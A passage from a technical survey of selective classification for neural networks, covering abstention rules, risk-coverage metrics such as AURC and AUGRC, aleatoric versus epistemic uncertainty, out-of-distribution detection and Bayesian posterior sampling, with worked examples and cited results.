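For the cows and camels, $c = 0.1$ gives the same 0.90 threshold as before, so the averaged classifier answers when shape and background agree and abstains when they conflict. It also abstains on a photograph so blurred that each hypothesis gives both labels a probability of 0.5. If 20% of the photographs are conflicts like the cow on sand and the rest are clear, the expected loss with equal priors is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. A classifier that always answered would have an expected loss of $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2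 \times 0.5 = 0.14$.

This classifier abstains only when the label is uncertain, so it needs no separate out-of-distribution detector. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best score for such a detector is $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, the density of out-of-distribution inputs divided by that of in-distribution inputs. This ratio does not depend on the loss assigned to errors.

Chow's rule gives the same answer for the blurred photograph and the cow on sand, although more data could resolve only the uncertainty about the cow. Abstaining based only on epistemic uncertainty is a different task with a different best score.

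### Scores and trained rejectors

A single network's confidence score is usually its top softmax probability, the highest probability it assigns to any label. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks and takes the top one. The two scores can rank inputs differently. Suppose three networks all give "cat" a probability of 0.90 for one photograph, but 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20 for another. The first network alone scores the second photograph higher. The ensemble's scores are 0.90 and 0.71, so it would abstain on the second photograph first.

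Both scores are estimates of $p(y|x)$, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* notes are difficult to get right with deep networks. However, Chow's rule does not need the exact probability, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates for two labels and $c = 0.2$. Once we know that a label's probability is above 0.8, knowing whether it is also above 0.88 or 0.96 does not change the decision. A method could therefore learn directly which side of the threshold an input is on.

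Trained rejectors learn when to abstain while they learn the labels, and they don't need examples marked as too hard. SelectiveNet adds a second output to the network, which gives each input a selection score between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average loss over the selected inputs, with a penalty if their share falls below a target coverage, so inputs with a high loss get low scores. Deep Gamblers adds "abstain" to the list of labels and treats each prediction as a bet. The stake on the correct label earns a fixed multiple, the stake on "abstain" is returned unchanged, and the stakes on the other labels are lost. Training maximises the logarithm of the payout, so the network learns to stake more on "abstain" when no label is probable enough. Self-adaptive training also adds an "abstain" option and, after a period of ordinary training, replaces each training label with a running average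 of that label and the network's own predictions. If the predictions keep disagreeing with the label, part of its weight moves to "abstain".

Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, question whether adding a selection head or an "abstain" output to a classifier is useful. Their results suggest that methods with these parts do well because the training produces a classifier that generalises better. They report better results when they ignore the added parts and rank inputs by the ordinary classification scores.

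Under covariate shift, a rejector may not learn when to abstain, because it learns from the losses on the training inputs. In the cow and camel photographs, shape and background always agree and the label noise is the same throughout, so a rejector would not learn from those losses to abstain on a cow on sand. A deep ensemble can abstain there only if some of its networks learned to use shape and others background, whereas a Bayesian average abstains because the prior included both hypotheses.

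### The risk-coverage curve

A comparison at one threshold can be misleading, since one method may be better at 50% coverage and another at 90%. A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage. To compute it, sort the test inputs by confidence and answer them one at a time, starting with the most confident. Here are the ten inputs from the example in the first section:

| Inputs answered | Lowest score answered | Errors so far | Coverage | Selective risk |
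|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1 | 50% | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 1 | 60% | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 1 | 70% | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 2 | 80% | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 2 | 90% | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 3 | 100% | 0.300 |

The curve plots the last column against coverage. It is jagged because each error raises the selective risk and each later correct answer lowers it.

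The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compute it as the average of the selective risks, which is 0.128 here. They interpret it as the expected selective risk at a coverage level chosen uniformly at random.

### What AUGRC corrects

AURC gives a lot of weight to errors at the top of the ranking. An error at rank $k$ raises the selective risk at every coverage from that point on, and it raises it most where the classifier has answered few inputs. With $n$ test inputs, it adds

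$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

to the area. Among ten inputs, an error at the top adds 0.293 and one at the bottom adds 0.01.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that because of this weighting AURC can prefer a classifier that is worse in every respect that matters. Their example has 20 predictions, but ten are enough:

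| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Pairs in which the correct answer ranks above the error | 50% | 43% |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Classifier A makes fewer errors and separates them better from its correct answers, yet B has the lower AURC.

Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, AUGRC. Selective risk divides the number of wrong answers by the number of inputs answered, whereas generalised risk divides it by the number of all inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. An error at rank $k$ therefore adds $(n-k+1)/n^2$ to the area, an amount that falls in equal steps down the ranking. AUGRC is the probability that the classifier answers a random input and gets it wrong when the threshold is set at the score of another random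 input.

For a large test set, Traub and colleagues derive

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random error. Raising either one lowers AUGRC, so it cannot prefer B in the table. A classifier with 90% accuracy has an AUGRC of 0.05 if its scores are random and 0.005 if they separate right from wrong perfectly.

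The choice of measure affects published comparisons. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they compared a score from Deep Gamblers with one from Monte Carlo dropout. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and ranked its predictions better by confidence, but dropout had the better AURC. A few very confident errors, out of the 446 that the Deep Gamblers network made, had a large effect on its AURC. The images involved were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly measuring labelling mistakes.

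Selective risk remains useful once someone has chosen a threshold, because a patient who has received an answer wants to know how often such answers are wrong, not how often the system gives a wrong answer across all patients. AUGRC is better for comparing methods before then.

### The perfect-ordering bound

Even an ideal ranking cannot correct wrong labels. It can only make the classifier give its correct answers first. If a classifier has an accuracy of $a$ without abstaining, its accuracy at coverage $\kappa$ is at most

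$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,\kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \kappa \le a,\\ a/\kappa & \text{if } \kappa > a.\end{cases}$$

A classifier with 90% accuracy could therefore reach 100% at 90% coverage. At 95% coverage, it answers 95 of every 100 inputs and gets at most 90 right, so its accuracy is at most 94.7%. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that a score would reach this bound if it ranked every correct answer above every error. The classifier with the ten inputs above has an accuracy of 70%, so it could reach 100% at 70% coverage, but it gets six out of seven right, or 86%.

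Rabanser compares methods by the area between this bound and the accuracy that they achieve. Smaller areas are better. For scale, random scores would give a classifier with 90% accuracy an area of about 0.095. The results below are averages over five training runs with networks of the same size, and the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs:

| Method | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
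|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| SelectiveNet | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Disagreement during training | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.011 |

The method in the last row, which Rabanser helped develop, stores the network at several points during a single training run and abstains when the stored versions disagree with the final label. It needs much less training than an ensemble and gave the smallest area on two datasets, but the largest on traffic signs.

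Deep ensembles cut the single network's area by about half or more on the first three datasets, while Monte Carlo dropout did not reduce it on any. SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training also beat the single network on those three. Rabanser scored both by their top softmax probability, following Feng and colleagues, so the improvement cannot come from the rejectors' outputs. This supports the view that the training improves the classifier itself, but the table doesn't show whether scoring by the rejectors' outputs would have done better or worse.

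The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) depends on accuracy as well as ranking, since a classifier that makes few errors has few to rank wrongly. Paplhám and colleagues therefore use a normalised AURC, which is 0 for the best possible score and 1 for a random one. Their best possible score orders inputs by the true chance of error, which they estimate from images labelled by many people. This is a lower standard than perfect ordering, because nobody can predict the outcome of a truly ambiguous case. If every answer has a 90% chance of being right, no score can raise expected accuracy above 90% at any coverage, even though perfect ordering could reach 100%.

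### Where the gap comes from

Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap to the perfect-ordering bound into five parts: label noise, limited model capacity, ranking error, sampling error and a remainder. For labels 0 and 1, let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability of label 1, and let $\eta_h(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's answer is right. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that it answers at a given coverage, and $A^*$ the equally large set with the highest $\eta_h$. Their theorem, before the remainder, is

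$$\text{gap} \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[1-\max(\eta,1-\eta)\big]}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{A}\,\lvert\eta_h-\eta\rvert}_{\text{capacity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{A^*}[\eta_h]-\mathbb{E}_{A}[\eta_h]}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{C\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{sampling}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average over the inputs in $A$. The bound is meant to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ for $n$ test inputs and some constant $C$. The noise term is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the answered inputs. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs. The remainder covers imperfect optimisation and distribution shift, which widened the gap in their experiments.

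The theorem is incorrect as stated because its capacity term doesn't measure how good the answers are. Whenever the classifier answers 1, $\eta_h$ equals $\eta$ by definition, so the term is zero even if 1 is a bad answer. For example, if the true probability of 1 is 0.1 everywhere, a classifier that always answers 1 has 10% accuracy at any coverage. Perfect ordering would reach 100% accuracy at 10% coverage, so the gap there is 0.9. But the noise term is 0.1 and the capacity and ranking terms are zero, so with unlimited test data the theorem would limit the gap to 0.1. Conversely, a classifier that always answers 0 is as good as possible here, yet its capacity term is 0.8.

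Replacing $\lvert\eta_h-\eta\rvert$ with $\max(\eta,1-\eta)-\eta_h$ fixes the bound. The new term is the regret, which is how much the classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error on the same input. It is 0.8 for the classifier that always answers 1 and 0 for the one that always answers 0. The bound for the first classifier becomes $0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9$, which equals its gap.

After this repair, the noise and capacity terms sum to the error rate on the answered inputs, so the bound would hold even without the ranking term. Averaging both terms over $A^*$ instead of $A$ is more informative. Noise, regret and ranking error then sum to exactly the gap, as long as coverage does not exceed the classifier's accuracy.

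Rabanser and Papernot's experiments measure the gap directly, so the error in the theorem does not affect them. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, accuracy fell further below the bound as noise increased. It also fell further below the bound when the test was restricted to photographs whose labels people disagreed on. Larger networks came closer to the bound than smaller ones on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) and Stanford Cars (photographs of 196 car models). But Rabanser and Papernot caution that a larger network often improves the ranking too, so it is hard to attribute the gain to one source.

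### Calibration and ranking

Better calibration does not necessarily improve the ranking of inputs by confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 0.99 to inputs it gets right 90% of the time and 0.95 to inputs it gets right 80% of the time. Changing these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.80 makes it calibrated but keeps the order the same, so at any given coverage it answers the same inputs and makes the same errors.

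Temperature scaling can change the order of inputs ranked by top probability only when there are three or more labels, because the scaled top probability then also depends on how the rest is divided among the other labels. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which two inputs have top probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512. Dividing the scores by 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, reversing their order. They argue that such reversals are rare.

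They tested this on CIFAR-100 with three sizes of network. Temperature scaling made the networks better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training reduced it slightly, and ensembles of five networks reduced it most. Some other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, so it discards the order among those inputs.

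Bayesian averaging can change the order even with two labels, because the variance of the score, $s^2$ in the previous section's formula, differs between inputs. Suppose one input has a mean score of $m = 4$ and $s^2 = 25$, and another has $m = 2.5$ and almost no variance. The MAP model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.92, while the averaged model gives them 0.77 and 0.92, so the two models would abstain on different inputs first. Whether the new order is better depends on whether the variance is larger where the model is more often wrong.

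To measure how much a ranking could be improved, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information missing from the confidence score. On CIFAR-10, the second network's gain was small over every method. On CIFAR-100, the gain was large over single networks, with or without temperature scaling, but small over ensembles and self-adaptive training. On Stanford Cars, it was small only over ensembles.

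Calibration still matters when the threshold is based on the losses for errors and abstentions. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of $c = 0.1$, and a network gives 0.95 to a group of inputs on which it is right only 80% of the time. Under Chow's rule, the network answers them all, with an average loss of 0.2, twice the loss from abstaining. Temperature scaling could fix this by lowering those probabilities below 0.9, without changing the risk-coverage curve.

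## Do noisy labels and missing knowledge call for the same abstention?

A classifier using Chow's rule abstains on both the cow on sand and the blurred photograph, although more labels could help only with the cow. Whether the classifier should treat the two differently depends mainly on what happens after it abstains.

### The entropy decomposition

The two photographs have the same posterior predictive, so we need to look at the individual hypotheses to tell them apart. The usual method compares entropies. In bits, the entropy of a prediction is $H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is 0 for a certain label and 1 for two equally probable ones. The entropy of the averaged prediction always splits into two parts:

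$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y|x,\mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w|\mathcal{D})}\,H\big[p(y|x,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;w\,|\,x,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the hypotheses' predictions. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much learning the true $w$ would reduce the label's entropy on average. This term is zero when all the hypotheses make the same prediction.

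| Photograph | Probability of "cow" under the two hypotheses | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Blurred | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For a deep ensemble, the averages are over its networks instead of the posterior. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that such ensembles usually have only five to ten members, which makes the approximation coarse.

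Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) note in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who is forced to decide. The source may matter for a classifier that can abstain, because it isn't forced to decide.

### Abstaining where the regret is high

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose a classifier that abstains only when it lacks knowledge. They compare it with an ideal predictor that knows the true $w$ but sees the same input. An answer costs its loss minus the ideal predictor's loss, and an abstention costs a fixed amount $\delta$. They prove that the best policy is to predict as usual from the posterior predictive, but to abstain when the expected regret exceeds $\delta$. If every error costs 1, the expected regret is

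$$E(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(w|\mathcal{D})}\Big[\max_y p(y|x,w)\Big] - \max_y p(y|x,\mathcal{D}).$$

This is $0.95 - 0.5 = 0.45$ for the cow on sand and $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ for the blurred photograph. With $\delta = 0.1$, the classifier abstains on the cow but answers for the blurred photograph, even though its answer there is no better than chance.

Franc and Paplham also show that the expected regret equals the mutual information if the loss is the negative log-probability of the true label. For squared loss, it is the posterior variance of the predicted mean, which in linear regression is the $s^2(x)$ of the earlier formula. Scores based on different losses can disagree. Suppose two equally probable hypotheses give "cow" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55. The mutual information is 0.17 bits, but the expected regret is zero if the loss counts errors, because "cow" is the best answer under both hypotheses.

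Answering with a coin toss makes sense if nobody else could do better. Suppose that a referral costs 0.1 and goes to an expert who knows the true rule but sees only the same photograph. The expert will also be wrong about half of the blurred photographs, and those errors cost as much as the classifier's. The expected costs are:

| Photograph | Answer | Refer to an expert who sees the same photograph | Refer to someone who can find out the true label |
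|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Blurred | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Let $A$ be the error rate of an ideal predictor and $E$ the classifier's additional error. If answering has an expected loss of $A+E$ and consulting an expert has an expected loss of $A+0.1$, referral is worthwhile only if $E$ exceeds 0.1. Total uncertainty is a better guide than $E$ alone when the fallback can establish the label itself, as a biopsy can for a suspicious scan, or when abstaining means doing nothing and incurring a fixed loss.

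Many fallbacks lie in between. A doctor who examines the patient has information that the scan lacks, and so might avoid half of the ideal predictor's errors. The expected loss from referring is then $0.1 + A/2$, so referring is better than predicting if $E + A/2$ exceeds 0.1. Noise still counts towards abstaining, but half as much as missing knowledge.

Franc and Paplham tested their rule on simulated data, with cubic curves drawn from a known prior and a known amount of noise at each input. Over 3,000 trials, the epistemic score gave the lowest regret at every training set size, averaged over all levels of coverage. With few examples, abstaining on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. With more examples, noise made up most of the total, and abstaining on total uncertainty gave results closer to those of a score based on noise alone. The posterior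 was exact in this experiment, so the results confirm the theorem but do not show that a neural network can estimate regret well.

### Limits on both risk and regret

A hospital might want to limit its overall error rate and also the errors that a better model would have avoided. Paplhám and colleagues work out the best policy for such a case. Let $A^*(x)$ be the expected loss of the best possible predictor under the true $p(y|x)$, and let $E^*(x)$ be the classifier's regret, so that its own expected loss is $A^* + E^*$. The goal is to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the average loss on the answered inputs below one limit and the average regret below another. Their theorem says that the best classifier answers if

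$$(1-\lambda)\,A^*(x) + \lambda\,E^*(x) \le \tau,$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some $\lambda$ between ½ and 1 that depend on the two limits.

To see why, suppose we replace the two limits with penalties of $\mu_1$ per unit of loss and $\mu_2$ per unit of regret. The penalty for answering an input is then $\mu_1(A^*+E^*) + \mu_2E^*$, which equals $\mu_1A^* + (\mu_1+\mu_2)E^*$. Regret counts towards both limits and noise only towards the limit on loss, so the weight on regret is at least as large as the weight on noise. If only the limit on loss matters, $\mu_2$ is zero and the weights are equal, which gives the usual threshold on total uncertainty. If only the limit on regret matters, $\mu_1$ is zero and noise has no weight. The doctor who removes half of the unavoidable errors corresponds to $\lambda = 2/3$.

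The theorem uses the true $A^*$ and $E^*$, but most datasets have only one label per input, which is not enough to measure either. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used datasets in which several people labelled each image, and treated the share of votes for each label as the true $p(y|x)$. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The DCIC collection has eight datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species. APPA-REAL has several guesses of the person's age for each face photograph.

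They compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and several other approximate Bayesian methods. They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic scores identified inputs with high regret, then used the same scores to rank them on three other tasks: selective prediction, out-of-distribution detection and active learning (choosing the inputs whose labels would improve the model most). A rank correlation of 1 between two tasks means that the methods rank in the same order on both, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

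| Correlation with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection, similar / very different images | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, two runs of the regret task ranked the methods almost identically (correlation 0.93), so random variation between training runs does not explain the low correlations there. These figures use log loss. With two other losses, the regret ranking agreed somewhat better with out-of-distribution detection, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.53.

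Active learning differs because the value of a label depends on how much it improves predictions for all inputs, while regret concerns one input. Choosing labels by regret, even the true regret, generally gave worse labels than using standard scores such as the entropy of the network's prediction.

Paplhám and colleagues trace the 0.96 correlation with selective prediction to the data, so it does not show that total and epistemic uncertainty are nearly interchangeable in general. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the expected loss, and ranking the images by loss or by regret gave almost the same order. The correlation was weaker when networks had less left to learn. On one tree dataset, it was 0.98 for networks trained on one label per image, but 0.25 for networks trained on all the votes, whose remaining errors came mostly from noise.

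If a method estimated $A^*$ and $E^*$ separately, a user could weight the two estimates to suit the purpose. Current methods gain little from this. On the two datasets where loss and regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the best achievable trade-offs than its best single estimate. On most other datasets, one score was nearly optimal for every purpose, so those datasets could not show whether separate estimates help.

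The benchmark has several limitations. People's votes are only a stand-in for the true $p(y|x)$. The measured regret also includes errors from imperfect training and the limits of the model class, which a posterior within that class may not reflect. Paplhám and colleagues used one network architecture per dataset and three to five training runs. The images for the regret task resembled the training images, but a covariate shift can add many inputs like the cow on sand, which has little noise but may have high regret. The agreement between loss and regret might not hold under such a shift.

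### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task

Thresholding the density ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$ detects the most out-of-distribution inputs for any given rate of false alarms, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The ratio doesn't depend on labels, so it doesn't measure whether the classifier is likely to be right. If all the training photographs are in colour, a black-and-white photograph of a cow on grass has an infinite ratio. But both hypotheses label it "cow", so the classifier should answer.

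Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this mismatch undermines most existing detectors. Some detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign, and others measure whether its internal features are unusual, but neither measurement establishes whether the input came from a different distribution. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "cat", because it never needed to learn features that distinguish aeroplanes from animals.

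Their experiments show errors in both directions. Some images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 categories, show objects from several of those categories. Networks trained on ImageNet were often unsure about these ambiguous images. They were more uncertain about an image from outside the 1,000 categories than about an ambiguous one only about 60% of the time. The networks were too sure about other unfamiliar images. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, scores based on label uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks and several test sets.

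Some of these would not count as errors for an abstaining classifier. Li and colleagues tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The detectors failed to flag more than 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a different dataset. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model need not abstain on the pairs it labels correctly. Li and colleagues say that people often want models to handle mild covariate shifts instead of flagging them. Training a network to make uncertain predictions on a set of unrelated images improved detection on most of their benchmarks of new categories, but reduced its accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%.

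They also argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited training data, the posterior would shrink to a single hypothesis and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their experiment, a classifier with a Bayesian last layer learned to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As its training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection worsened, approaching the MAP model's performance.

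This argument assumes that the training data would eventually determine the rule everywhere. In the cow and camel example the data never do, and the mutual information for a cow on sand stays at 0.71 bits after a million ordinary photographs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves more generally that some uncertainty is not due to noise and does not shrink with any amount of data from the usual source, but disappears after one observation of a different kind. We therefore cannot define epistemic uncertainty both as mutual information and as the part that vanishes with more training data.

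Paplhám and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues that detection and regret are separate tasks, but they point out that the best score changes if detection is combined with the classifier's own task. Suppose that some inputs show neither a cow nor a camel, so that any answer is wrong, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is one of them. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$, the classifier should answer only if

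$$(1-\pi(x))\,\max_y p(y|x,\mathcal{D}) \ge 1-c.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and a top probability of 0.95, the classifier should abstain once $\pi(x)$, the probability that the input shows something other than a cow or camel, exceeds about 5%. If one input in a hundred shows some other object, $\pi(x)$ passes that threshold when the input is more than 5.5 times as probable among those objects as among cows and camels. The density ratio is then useful, but only together with the label probabilities. Under pure covariate shift, no inputs show other objects, because the same labelling rule still applies.

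Estimating $\pi(x)$ requires some idea of what unfamiliar inputs look like. Li and colleagues show that a model of the familiar inputs alone isn't enough, using one-dimensional data in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and 2, both with variance 1. Ranking inputs by how low their density is under the familiar distribution puts an unfamiliar input above a familiar one 86% of the time. Ranking by the ratio of the two densities does so 92% of the time, because it doesn't flag inputs far to the left, where unfamiliar inputs are even rarer than familiar ones.

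### Is mutual information the right measure?

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the entropy decomposition but object to the names of its parts. If a learner knows nothing about an input, so that the true probability of "cow" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the decomposition gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. A learner who knows that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 knows more, yet has a full bit of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance.

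Franc and Paplham reply that this notion of ignorance may not be what an abstaining classifier needs. An expert who knew the true probability would still be wrong 25% of the time in the first case but never in the second. Consulting the expert would reduce the error rate by the expected regret, which is 25 percentage points in the first case and 50 in the second, so the case with more conflict is the better one to refer.

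Another of Wimmer and colleagues' examples is harder to dismiss. Suppose the true probability of "cow" is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 for one input, and anywhere between 0.45 and 0.85 for another. Mutual information is slightly higher for the second input, at 0.043 bits against 0.039. (Wimmer and colleagues give 0.08 for the second, but the integral comes to 0.043.) But the expected regret in error rate is 0.1 for the first input and only 0.006 for the second, where "cow" is very likely the best answer. A classifier that abstained on high mutual information would refer the wrong input first.

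They also object to adding the two parts, because the aleatoric term is only an estimate based on the current posterior. In the first example, the estimate is 0.72 bits before any data arrive, even if the true label has no noise. They found similar problems in their experiments. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the data had not changed. On images from outside the known classes, a Gaussian approximation to the posterior attributed nearly all of the extra uncertainty to missing knowledge, while a deep ensemble divided it between the two parts.

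In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) suggest replacing these two categories with quantities derived from a decision. The uncertainty of a prediction is then the expected loss of the best action under current beliefs. This is the variance for squared loss, the entropy for log loss, and one minus the top probability when the loss counts errors, as in Chow's rule. The reducible part is how much this loss should fall with more data, which depends on the methods of learning and data collection. For a cow on sand, one labelled photograph of the same kind would reduce the chance of error from 0.5 to about 0.1, whereas adding ordinary photographs would not reduce it. Mutual information only estimates the long-run reduction in entropy, and Bickford Smith and colleagues found that it could be far off even in simple simulations with exact inference.

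They also warn that a model's uncertainty cannot by itself show whether the model is trustworthy. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives a formula for this, based on how surprising labels drawn from the model's averaged prediction would be under the true $p(y|x)$. For log loss, the average surprise is the expected entropy plus the mutual information plus the divergence of the averaged prediction from the truth. Suppose every hypothesis in the posterior classifies by background, but the true label depends on shape. For a cow on sand, the expected entropy is 0.29 bits and the mutual information is zero, so neither total nor epistemic uncertainty would lead the classifier to abstain. The divergence is 3.8 bits, but nobody can compute it from the model alone.

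## How are Bayesian predictions computed for neural networks, and how do they fare under shift?

The examples so far averaged over a handful of hypotheses. For a neural network, every setting of the weights is a hypothesis. There are too many to average over, so practical methods average over a small number of networks. These methods differ in how they find the networks and how much computation they need.

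### Why the exact average is out of reach

The denominator of Bayes' rule and the posterior predictive are both integrals with one dimension per weight. These integrals have exact formulas for linear regression with Gaussian noise, but not for neural networks. Evaluating them on a grid is also infeasible, because with ten values per weight, a network with 870,000 weights, small by current standards, would need $10^{870{,}000}$ evaluations.

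Random sampling avoids the grid. If we could draw $S$ settings $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(S)}$ from the posterior, we could estimate the average as

$$p(y|x,\mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y|x,w^{(s)}).$$

The error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, regardless of the number of weights. With 30 independent draws, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most $0.5/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.09, and it is much smaller if the draws mostly agree.

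The hard part is drawing samples from the posterior, because settings picked at random from the prior fit the training data so badly that practically none would count. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes methods that search for samples of the true posterior from methods that replace the posterior with a simpler distribution that is easy to sample.

### Sampling from the posterior

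Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape. The height at each point is

$$U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D}|w) - \log p(w),$$

so the settings with high posterior density lie in the valleys. In each round, the algorithm gives the ball a random push $v$, follows its motion in small steps and proposes the point where it ends up. Exact motion would keep the total energy $U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2$ constant, but finite steps introduce errors. If the energy has risen by $\Delta$, the algorithm accepts the new point with probability $e^{-\Delta}$, and otherwise it counts the old point again. A rise of 0.1, for example, gives a 90% chance of acceptance. With this correction, the visited points follow the posterior in the long run. Only differences in $U$ matter, so the unknown denominator of Bayes' rule cancels.

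Each small step requires a pass through the whole training set, and one sample takes many steps. The ball may also take impractically long to travel from one valley to another. Seligmann and colleagues therefore describe Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as typically infeasible for deep learning, and they use existing samples from it only as a reference for judging cheaper methods. (Closeness to the posterior does not guarantee good predictions under shift, as Izmailov and colleagues found.)

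Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is a cheaper relative. It changes ordinary training by adding random noise $\epsilon_k$ at every step:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla\widehat{U}(w_k) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon_k.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla\widehat{U}$ is the slope of the landscape, estimated from a small batch of examples. The noise keeps the weights from settling at the lowest point, and the user stores some of the weight settings along the way as samples. The method has no acceptance test, so the samples follow the posterior only approximately.

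### Methods that explore one region

Other methods describe a single region of good weights with a simple distribution and sample from that.

Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own Gaussian, with a mean and a variance, and treats the weights as independent. Training adjusts the means and variances to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}|w)\big] + \text{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big],$$

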